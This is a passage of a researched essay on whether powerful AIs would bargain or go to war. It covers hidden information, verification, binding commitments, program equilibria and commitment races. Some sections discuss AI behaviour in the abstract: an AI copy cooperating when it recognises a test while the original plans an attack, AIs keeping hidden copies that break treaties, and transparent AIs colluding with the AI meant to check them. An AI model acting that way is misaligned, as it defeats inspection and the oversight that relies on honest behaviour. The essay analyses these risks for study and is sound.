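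If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is about 1 per cent of the maximum with 100 powerholders. It rises to 9 per cent with 1,000, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with 100,000. Adding more powerholders beyond that makes no difference, because it adds as many rivals as bodhisattvas on average.

Forethought also considers cases where most people want distant resources for themselves. They may still share a weaker wish for some common good, and could agree to contribute to it together. If each person values a unit spent on the common good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on their own project, everyone at least breaks even once 1/*m* people join. For example, if ten people each value the common good at 0.11, each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 units of value for every unit they give up.

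Smaller deals can get in the way. If the ten came from five countries, two from each, and valued their own country's glory at 0.8, each pair could get 1.6 by cooperating on that instead. (Forethought illustrates this with twenty people from ten countries, but by its own formula they would get 2.2 from the common good and should prefer it.)

Having more powerholders may also improve how they think about their values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, and a rare moral view may contain an insight that others would accept if somebody powerful developed it. Forethought expects most of the benefit from hearing objections to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders, and most of the benefit from developing rare views to come from the first 10,000.

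The main downside Forethought models is the risk of a "destroyer", someone who would ruin the universe or threaten to. It guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do this if they could. When it adds destroyers to the main model, adding more powerholders stops helping once there are about 10,000. It gives this result less weight because it thinks one person probably couldn't destroy so much.

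These numbers depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are runs from one person in four to one in a million, and the best number of powerholders is high largely because that range includes the possibility that they are very rare. Forethought acknowledges this and suspects that the true best number is higher than its models' estimates. It also warns that the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike than randomly chosen people, which makes coups by small groups look even worse.

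A more basic limitation for many-to-many alignment is that the main model assumes an auction whose results everybody respects. It estimates what different values could gain from trade once the parties can make deals and keep them, so it gives no evidence that powerful AIs would make deals or keep them. Its results also depend on how many people's values have power, rather than on the number of AIs. One merged AI that gave real weight to a million people's values might do as well by these standards as a million separate powerholders, and a thousand AIs that all served the same small clique would do little better than one AI serving it.

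## How hidden information can lead to conflict

In the original seabed example, both AIs knew North had a 0.6 chance of winning a war. Suppose instead South has been secretly building underwater drones, and only South's AI knows how good they are. The field is still worth 100 units, but each side now loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. South is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance.

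| | What war is worth to South's AI | What war is worth to North's AI |
|---|---|---|
| South is strong | 60 − 10 = 50 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| South is weak | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 |

North's AI offers South a share of the field, and if South's AI refuses, they fight. South's AI accepts any offer at least as good as war. An offer of 50 always brings peace and leaves North with 50. An offer of 10 leaves North with 90 if South is weak, but a strong South refuses it, and war is then worth only 30 to North's AI. If North's AI thinks South is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 to it on average, more than the 50 it gets from the high offer. So it offers 10, and war follows half the time.

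Neither AI has made a mistake. When South is strong, any split that gives it between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war, but North's AI doesn't know that South is strong. If it thought South was equally likely to be strong or weak, it would make the safe offer only if war cost each side more than 20. With the original costs, it would make that offer only if it thought South was more than two-thirds likely to be strong.

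North's AI could try a low offer first and raise it after a refusal. But if South's AI expected a better offer, it would refuse the low one even when South was weak.

A skilled negotiator can still be tempted to gamble. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), which analyses a war much like this one, cites a 2017 experiment on negotiating programs. When negotiating with people, a program trained by rewarding good deals failed to reach agreement more often than one trained to imitate human negotiators. The first program was primitive by today's standards, but a far better negotiator would face the same odds as North's AI if it couldn't see the drones.

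### Why South's AI can't just say it is strong

If North's AI believed a claim of strength, a weak South would make the claim too and get 50 instead of 10, so North's AI learns nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that the side making the demand will generally demand the same amount whatever the other side announces, if announcements carry no penalty, and the risk of war stays the same.

He finds this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

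South could try to prove its strength with an expensive military display. But a weak South would gain 40 if North's AI mistook it for a strong one, so the display would convince North's AI only if it cost a weak South more than 40. A strong South wouldn't spend close to that much, because it can already expect 50 from fighting. To work, the display must therefore cost a strong state much less than a weak one. Moves that risk war meet this condition because a strong state has less to fear from war, but they can start the war they were meant to prevent.

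Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war over something minor because conceding would suggest to other states that it can't bear the losses of a war. Similarly, in a world with several powerful AIs, South's AI might refuse a reasonable deal with North because accepting it could lead other rivals to make demands of their own.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that for a large class of bargains, no procedure can always succeed. Even if clever AIs designed a better way to negotiate than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would still sometimes fail in these bargains.

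Their theorem concerns a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. The two values could fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, and knowing one gives no clue to the other. The theorem shows that, without a subsidy from an outsider, no procedure can both transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more and ensure that neither party ever expects to lose by taking part.

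This result covers every possible set of rules. Whatever tactics the parties use, a coordinator could ask them for their true values and then carry out those tactics for them. If either party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by changing its tactics in the original negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore need to consider only procedures in which honesty is each party's best policy.

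Suppose North's AI might sell a refinery to South's AI, and its value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best possible results come from having both AIs name a price in secret and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. But the seller has a reason to ask for more than the refinery is worth to it, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. A seller that values the refinery at 50 asks for about 58, and a buyer that values it at 60 offers about 48, so they miss a trade that would have helped both.

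Under these rules, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer values the refinery at least 25 units more than the seller does. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute about 17 units, as much as the chance to trade is worth on average.

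The theorem doesn't directly cover the secret drones, because South has only two possible strengths. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with two possible values on each side in which a fixed price works perfectly. But hidden strength can make war unavoidable for a similar reason. A procedure that always prevented war would have to give South the same share whether it was strong or weak, since a weak South would otherwise pose as a strong one. That share would have to be at least 50, leaving North with at most 50. If North's AI thinks South is 70 per cent likely to be weak, it can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 from attacking at once, so it won't accept such a procedure.

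The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption and find cases where the parties can always trade efficiently. More importantly for AIs, the theorem assumes that neither party can prove what it says.

### Disclosure and unravelling

AIs might be much better than governments at proving things about themselves, because one program can examine another's code. If South's AI could prove how strong South was, it might end up doing so even when the truth was unflattering. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argue that a party in this position may end up revealing everything.

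Suppose South's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and North's AI offers more the stronger it thinks South is. If South's AI always stayed silent, North's AI would assume the average, 0.4, so South's AI would do better to prove its strength when the true figure was 0.5 or 0.6. Once North's AI realises this, it takes silence to mean 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, which average 0.3, so South's AI also gains by proving a figure of 0.4. North's AI then takes silence to mean 0.2 or 0.3, which average 0.25, so South's AI gains by proving 0.3 too. South's AI gains nothing by proving 0.2, so its silence reveals that South is at its weakest. Economists call this process unravelling.

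In Milgrom's version, a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Milgrom concludes that the salesman will disclose everything if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. The second condition could easily fail between AIs. South's AI might stay silent because it doesn't know how well its drones would fight, or because it knows but can't prove it. North's AI then can't treat the silence as an admission of weakness. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers advisers who may or may not know the facts, and finds that they won't be fully honest when only they know whether they are informed.

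Unravelling also happens only if the strong gain something by proving their strength. In the drone example, if North's AI learned that South was strong, it would offer exactly 50, which South could already expect from war, so South's AI would have no reason to prove its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who expect the other side to use whatever it learns to push them down to the least they will accept. In some equilibria, a party that can prove facts about itself ends up worse off than if it could not.

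An arms race can persist for similar reasons. Suppose the field goes to whichever AI spends more on its fleet, and neither gets its money back. Each AI values the field at a figure between 0 and 100 that only it knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an equilibrium of this contest in which neither side reveals its value, even though it could. An AI that values the field at 80 spends 32 and wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is 64 − 32 = 32. If both could prove their values and let the one that valued the field more take it with a very small fleet, the same AI could expect to gain almost 64.

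### Proof that exposes a weakness

A party may also hide its strength because proving it would help its enemy. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to what the Japanese knew about their reformed army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia might have compromised if it had known this too. But it had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

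DiGiovanni and Clifton add a problem of this kind to their model of war. Suppose one of South's two main power stations has a fatal flaw, and North's AI doesn't know which. If North sabotages the flawed station, North gains 5 and South loses 20. If North tries the other one, it loses 10. North's AI won't guess, because guessing would lose North 2.5 on average. But if it inspects South's systems to check how strong South is, it will also find the flaw. A strong South that allowed the inspection would be offered 50 but then lose 20 to sabotage, leaving it with less than the 50 it can expect from war. So a strong South refuses the inspection, North's AI makes its low offer, and they fight.

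If South's AI could prove its strength without showing North's AI the power stations, this obstacle would disappear. That may be difficult if the proof requires handing over all of a neural network's weights, because the weights don't neatly separate information about strength from information about weakness.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, South's AI opens its systems only if North's AI has first bound itself to leave the power stations alone and to divide the field according to each side's true chance of winning. A strong South then gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak South gets 20 instead of 10. A weak South can't pose as a strong one, because its share depends on what the inspection finds. North's AI gets 40 or 80, an average of 60, which is no better than its gamble. If South's shares were slightly smaller, both sides would gain.

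They prove a general version of this result under three assumptions. First, each party can bind itself to a course of action that depends on what the others have bound themselves to do. Second, each party can give proof that can't be faked, and can withhold it from anyone who hasn't made the required commitment. Third, the parties have a source of random numbers they all trust. The parties can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could expect if it refused to cooperate and the others punished it. These outcomes include ones with no waste.

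The theorem shows that peace is possible between such AIs, but not that they would choose it. The same proof shows that they could also sustain many wasteful outcomes, and even the efficient outcomes divide the field in very different ways.

### Copies in a box

To carry out such a deal, each AI must examine the other's commitments without learning the secrets stored alongside them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full, but they can't affect anything outside it. They work out what each side has committed to do and to disclose, and report only that to the original AIs. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to reveal, the box deletes its contents.

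In the seabed dispute, the copies might report that South is strong and should get 60, and say nothing about the power stations. The copies do the negotiating and the box only stops leaks, so no arbitrator has to decide what is fair. But both AIs have to trust the box. If North built it, South's AI would have to make sure that North hadn't left itself a way to listen in, and a single leak would give away everything South's AI knew.

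DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal, and acknowledge that no present AI system or human institution has the abilities it requires.

### What an inspection might miss

Reading a copy's code is useful only if the inspector can understand it. Since nobody can yet read a neural network's aims reliably, even South's engineers might not be able to find out how much their AI would sacrifice to win the field. North's AI would have to find this out about a system built by a rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Governments that develop their systems in secret are unlikely to make such plans.

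A superhuman AI might interpret neural networks far better than people can, but the networks would also be more complicated. Clifton suggests that there may be a basic limit to what it could learn this way, because the only way to find out how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight might be to run computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in many situations.

The copy in the box also may not be the program that runs the fleet. South's AI could submit a peaceful copy and leave a different program in charge of the drones, or change its own code after the inspection. To rule this out, North would have to keep checking the computers that control South's weapons, which is much more intrusive than reading a copy once.

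Even an exact copy might recognise the test and cooperate in the box while the original planned to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton face a version of this problem in their design, in which programs predict one another by running simulations. They hide from each program how many layers of simulation it is in, so that it can't behave well in the simulations and cheat in the real decision. Hiding this from a superhuman AI could be much harder, since it might notice small differences between the box and the outside world.

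Strength is sometimes hard to measure even when nobody is hiding anything. If no one has ever fought a war with drones like South's, South's AI may have only a rough idea of its chances. Shared uncertainty need not prevent a deal, because if both AIs have the same evidence and put South's chance of winning at 0.4, they can divide the field on that basis. Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. But South's chances also depend on North's defences, so the two AIs would have the same information only if North's AI disclosed its secrets too.

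Some weapons lose their value once the other side knows how they work. If South's advantage came from a flaw in North's software, North could repair the flaw as soon as South's AI revealed it. So South's AI would show its evidence only if North's AI had already committed to settle as if the flaw were still there.

Conditional disclosure therefore helps only if the AIs can keep their promises. North's AI has to stick to the agreed split, and leave the power stations alone, even after it learns where the flaw is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence. It describes both hidden information and the difficulty of making binding agreements as serious risks, but presents the second as the greater concern.

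## Whether AIs could bind themselves to an agreement

Even if North's AI and South's AI had no secrets from each other, they might fight because one of them was about to become much stronger.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Suppose the seabed field will yield 50 units of metal this year and 50 next year, and then run out. North's AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, and the winner would take both years' metal. But South is building a new fleet, and once it is ready, North's chance will fall to 0.2. Whoever wins, each side would lose 10 units from fighting this year, or 5 from fighting next year.

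War now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to North's AI. South's AI could give North all 50 of this year's units to keep the peace. Next year, though, South's AI can set the terms and will offer only what North could get by fighting, 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5. Peace is therefore worth at most 50 + 5 = 55 to North's AI, so it attacks.

Both AIs would do better if South's AI also gave North 20 units next year. North would get 70 instead of 60, and South would get 30 instead of the 20 it can expect from war. But next year, South's AI could gain 15 units by offering 5 instead of 20, and nothing would stop it. North's AI can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe a promise of 20.

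The example follows Fearon's model of preventive war, in which the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

North's AI could also avoid the war by binding itself to fight next year over any offer below 12. South's AI would then offer 12, because it would keep 38 units and could expect only 35 from war. North would get 62 from peace, which is better than attacking now.

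*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a shift in power makes war certain, whoever sets the terms, when the shift is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could expect from fighting. In the example, it is 100 − 60 − 20 = 20. What South could expect from fighting rises from 20 this year to 35 next year, a shift of 15, so a deal remains possible if North can bargain hard enough. If North's chance of winning fell to 0.05, South could expect 42.5 next year. The shift would then be 22.5, and even the best terms South's AI could be trusted to keep would give North 57.5, less than the 60 it could expect from fighting now.

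A first-strike advantage can also rule out a deal. In the original dispute over a field worth 100 units, war cost North 10 and South 15. Suppose North has a 0.75 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.45 chance if South does. North's AI will keep an agreement only if North gets more than 65, and South's AI only if South gets more than 40, so no split satisfies both. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars by themselves, but they make other disputes harder to settle.

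### Why fast AI progress makes this worse

States usually need years to build ships and train soldiers, but a government could install a better AI on all its existing chips within days. With AI improving quickly, the balance of power could therefore change much faster than it did before 1914.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first country to build superintelligence could become too strong for anyone to punish it for breaking a treaty. It judges this more than 50 per cent likely, though the estimate is only a judgement. Other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the benefits. Without a guarantee, they may prefer to attack while they still can.

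*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs, offers a partial reason for optimism. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, a state would know that investing would provoke an attack, so it wouldn't invest. Preventive war over a military build-up therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building.

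That condition is easy to meet with AI. Satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are running. A country might also become much stronger through commercial AI research that it would be unwilling to give up even if everyone could see it.

Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. AIs bargaining over chips would face the same problem, since the side that received them could demand more next time. Powell's analysis suggests they might avoid war by transferring chips in small batches, so that no single transfer changed the balance much. But they couldn't spread out the effect of a discovery that suddenly doubled the speed of every chip.

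### Programs that read each other's code

AIs could avoid such wars if they could make promises they could not break. Software might make this possible. In the original seabed table, each AI gets 6 if both share and 3 if both grab, while an AI that grabs alone gets 9 and leaves the other with 1. Suppose each AI must let a program choose for it, and each program can read the other's code first.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this kind of game in 2004. In the seabed case, one program he considered would share if the other program's code was identical to its own, and otherwise grab. If both AIs submit it, both get 6. If South's AI submits anything else, North's program grabs, and South gets at most 3. Neither AI can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The payoffs haven't changed, but South's AI can no longer grab while North's shares,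 because a program that grabbed would have different code.

This kind of cooperation is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding one irrelevant comment to one program's code makes both programs grab. Writing one in Python and the other in C++ has the same effect. North's and South's engineers would have to agree on every character beforehand. They could instead list several acceptable programs, but they would then have to work out which programs to trust.

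A more flexible program could simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does. But if both programs do this, North's simulates South's, which simulates North's, and so on without end. In *Robust Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having each program occasionally cooperate without simulating the other. Suppose each program shares immediately with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise simulates the other. The chain of simulations then includes 20 programs on average, and the last one shares immediately. Each earlier program copies the next one's choice, so both North's and South's programs share.

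The random step lets an opponent gain a small advantage. If South's program always grabs, North's still shares 5 per cent of the time, so South averages 3.3 and North 2.9. But South would get 6 by submitting the same kind of program as North, so it has no reason to exploit the weakness.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead use a program, FairBot, that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

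When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them at first gave the wrong answer. Both programs in fact cooperate. For the seabed, the argument goes like this:

1. North's program shares if it finds a proof that South's shares, and South's shares if it finds a proof that North's does. Both facts can be proved from the code.
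2. Let *P* be the statement "both programs share". A proof of *P* would show that each program shares, so each program would find the proof it needs and share.
3. The programs can therefore prove that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, holds that whenever a system of arithmetic can prove "if *P* has a proof, *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
5. So *P* has a proof. Each program finds a proof that the other shares, and both share.

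The fourth step works because of a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so we can also prove that *L* has one. Combining this with *L* gives us a proof of *P*, and by the third step *P* is then true. We have now shown that if *L* has a proof, *P* is true. This is *L* itself, so we have proved *L*, and *P* follows.

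FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, because the proof depends on what the programs do. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different rules of proof. Barasz and colleagues let their programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer could do. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limits are high enough, and each program allows extra length for an opponent with longer code, the programs still cooperate.

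FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. In the seabed table, an AI that always shared would get 1 against PrudentBot, while one that used FairBot would get 6.

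Barasz and colleagues don't yet claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. They assume that programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited searches might take impossibly long to run. The paper also leaves bargaining unsolved. In the seabed table, sharing is the obvious way to cooperate, but if the AIs had to divide an uneven field, each could look for a proof that the other would accept a different split.

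### Too many stable outcomes

Conditional promises, like conditional disclosure, can make bad outcomes stable as well as good ones. Clifton draws on a 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai and others, of a kind game theorists call a folk theorem, about agents that can make their commitments depend on one another's. If the agents also share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable average outcome that gives each at least what it can guarantee itself. Here, either AI can guarantee itself at least 3 by grabbing, so any such outcome must give each AI at least 3.

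In one such outcome, both AIs share every time and get 6 each. In another, North grabs 60 per cent of the time while South shares, and both share the rest of the time, so North averages 7.8 and South 3. They could also both share a third of the time and both grab the rest, for an average of 4 each. In every case, each program follows the plan if the other does and grabs otherwise, so an AI that changes only its own program gets no more than 3. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, add that two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect are still an equilibrium.

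A program's behavior can also be hard to predict from how friendly its rule sounds. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). They call a program like FairBot DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". A government might prefer the friendlier-sounding CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

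But two CUPODs that can search long enough proofs both defect. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "grab" in place of "share". A proof that both programs grab would make both grab, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. In the seabed table, the suspicious programs get 6 each and the trusting ones get 3 each.

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled this using the symmetry between the two programs. Each is the other with "share" and "grab" swapped, so any proof that CUPOD shares can be turned into an equally long proof that DUPOC grabs. If DUPOC found the first proof, CUPOD would find the second and grab, contradicting the first. So neither program finds the proof it is looking for. DUPOC therefore grabs and gets 9, while CUPOD shares and gets 1.

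### Language models that write the programs

Language models can already write programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand other players' code. They showed models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled almost every name in the code.

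Newer models would probably do better, but this question is much easier than the one North's AI would face. A program that cooperates with a completely trusting partner might still break a promise to North.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the game, each able to read the other's code. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the other's previous one and the results so far. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

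The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour but loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. All three types of copy (cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising) generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The deceptive and payoff-maximising copies exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive ones didn't do much better than their opponents.

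The researchers also simulated evolution, with successful types becoming more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

We can learn little from these results about whether reading code can make cooperation possible in a single encounter. Each program played ten rounds, so it could punish defection in later rounds without reading its opponent's code. After the first stage, the programs relied much less on reading code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they tended towards variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The model had probably seen this strategy many times in training. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning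 did not settle on cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with formally defined programs instead of language models. The programs could have incomplete information about an opponent, as an AI might if it could question a rival but not read its weights. When the programs knew more about each other, they could sustain more cooperation, and simulated evolution produced more of it. Duclaux and colleagues warn that the same transparency could help an AI collude with another AI assigned to check its work.

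### What AIs could use in place of proofs

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, so AIs may need other ways to make their promises believable. Instead of merging completely, North's and South's AIs could jointly build a successor whose only aim was to carry out their treaty, and give it control of both mining fleets. They would have to check the successor's aims, as in a merger, and also make sure that neither of them could take its fleet back.

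Trusted hardware could do a simpler version of the same job. Each warship could carry a tamper-resistant chip that blocks its weapons from firing without a code from both states. The AIs would need to trust the chips rather than each other's minds, but they would have to inspect the factory that made the chips and watch for ships without one.

The AIs could also put down deposits. In the seabed table, an AI gains 3 by grabbing if the other shares and 2 if the other grabs. If each AI gave a third party a deposit worth 4 and lost it by grabbing, sharing would be better whatever the other did. To avert the preventive war, South's AI would need to put down a larger deposit, because it could gain 15 next year by breaking its promise. The third party would also have to keep the deposit safe from South's new fleet.

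Reputation can hold AIs to an agreement without a third party if they expect to deal with each other for long enough. Suppose they play the seabed game every year, and if either ever grabs, both grab from then on. An AI that grabs gains 3 this year and loses 3 in every later year. If there is at least a 50 per cent chance each year that the game will continue, an AI can't expect to gain overall by grabbing. But this fails if one successful attack would eliminate the other side, as in the gunslingers' case.

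Other powers could also punish an AI that broke its word, for example by refusing to trade with it. This would work only while they were together strong enough to hurt it, which they might not be if one country had a large lead in AI.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests making an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Such an AI would make the country's promises more believable, but it would have to disobey the government in some cases, which conflicts with ordinary alignment. An AI that always does whatever its government wants could be easier for its own people to control, but other countries could find it harder to trust because it can't make a binding promise that the government might later regret.

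South's AI might instead prevent the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new strength so that its rival doesn't attack. If South gave North enough ships to keep North's chance of winning at 0.4 next year, North could expect 15 from a war then. South's AI would have to offer at least that much, so peace would be worth 65 to North's AI, and it would no longer want to attack now.

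### Hidden copies and later changes

Tennenholtz's game assumes that the program each AI submits is the one that acts. But, as with the copies in a box, South's AI could submit a peaceful program and keep a hidden copy of itself that would break the treaty.

North's AI might still accept some risk of this. If South's AI has a hidden copy that will grab with probability *q*, sharing is worth 6 − 5*q* to North's AI, compared with 3 for no deal, so sharing is better as long as *q* is below 60 per cent. But if the hidden copy could destroy North, and North's AI valued that outcome at −100, North's AI would take the deal only if *q* was below about 3 per cent. Inspections good enough for a mining treaty might therefore be far too weak for a treaty about weapons that could destroy a state.

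Even if there are no hidden copies, South's AI may learn from experience, redesign itself or build a successor after making the promise, and South's government may order its engineers to retrain it. A proof about this year's code doesn't cover next year's code. South's AI would have to bind every later version of itself too, and North's AI would have to check each version or trust South's AI not to create one that would break the treaty.

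The two AIs could agree not to change at all, which would make them easier to check. But they would fall behind any other power that kept improving its AI, and might soon be too weak to enforce their treaty. If they allowed only changes that both had inspected, they would have to show each other their newest methods, which either could copy.

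## Incompatible demands and threats

An AI that can bind itself to keep a treaty can also bind itself to insist on a demand. If North's AI and South's AI each commit to taking a share of the seabed field, and the two shares add up to more than the whole field, they may go to war because both keep their commitments. The fourth premise of the argument for settlement, that the parties choose the same deal, can therefore fail even between AIs that have no secrets and never break a promise.

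### Chicken

Suppose each AI must either demand the whole field, backed by warships, or hold back. If both hold back, they share the field. North's utility comes first in each pair.

| | South's AI holds back | South's AI demands |
|---|---|---|
| North's AI holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| North's AI demands | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, grabbing was better whatever the other AI did, but in Chicken each AI does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If South's AI demands the field, North's AI gets 0 by holding back and −3 by demanding it too. If South's AI holds back, North's AI gets 2 by demanding and 1 by holding back. There are two equilibria in which one AI demands the field and the other holds back, and each AI prefers the one in which it makes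 the demand.

In a third equilibrium, each AI demands the field at random a quarter of the time. Each then gets 0.75 on average whether it demands the field or holds back, so neither can gain by changing how often it demands. Both demand the field, and therefore fight, one time in 16.

An AI that commits first can do much better than 0.75. Suppose North's AI irrevocably binds itself to demand the field, and South's AI learns of this before choosing. South's AI then gets 0 if it gives way and −3 if it demands the field too, so it gives way and North gets 2. A driver can make the same kind of commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

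The danger is that South's AI may already have committed without North's AI knowing. Let *r* be the chance of this. If an uncommitted South would give way, committing is worth 2 − 5*r* to North's AI. If the two would otherwise share, waiting is worth 1 − *r*. So committing looks better whenever *r* is below 25 per cent. South's AI can make the same calculation, and if both commit, they get −3 each and neither can back down.

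### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this could happen to very capable AIs. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe. Reputation restrains them when the stakes are low, since a child who hands over his lunch money today will face the bully again tomorrow. It may not restrain them when one dispute matters more than all later ones.

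An AI commits first in such a race if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own choice, even if the commitment itself isn't made earlier in time. AIs that can predict each other's reasoning might therefore start racing before they have met.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, each finds the other's demands outrageous, and neither can stop the war that follows.

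One objection is that no intelligent AI would make such an obviously risky commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes each AI to commit before it has thought enough to see the risk, although they would all be better off if they all thought for longer. Another objection is that people seldom fight to the death over threats. He answers that people can't rewrite themselves to keep a vow forever, while an AI might only need to change its code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and people do make brutal threats where no authority can stop them. A third objection is that an AI foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would accept other bad arguments too, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

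He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. The race needs some unusual conditions. An AI gains nothing from a commitment its rival never learns about, and a rival that can inspect commitments at once will rarely make a clashing one by accident. The danger arises when AIs can bind themselves faster than they can check on each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may discover too late that they have claimed 120 per cent between them.

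Better inspection also has a drawback. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can make aggressive commitments more believable, and therefore more tempting.

### Ways out of the race

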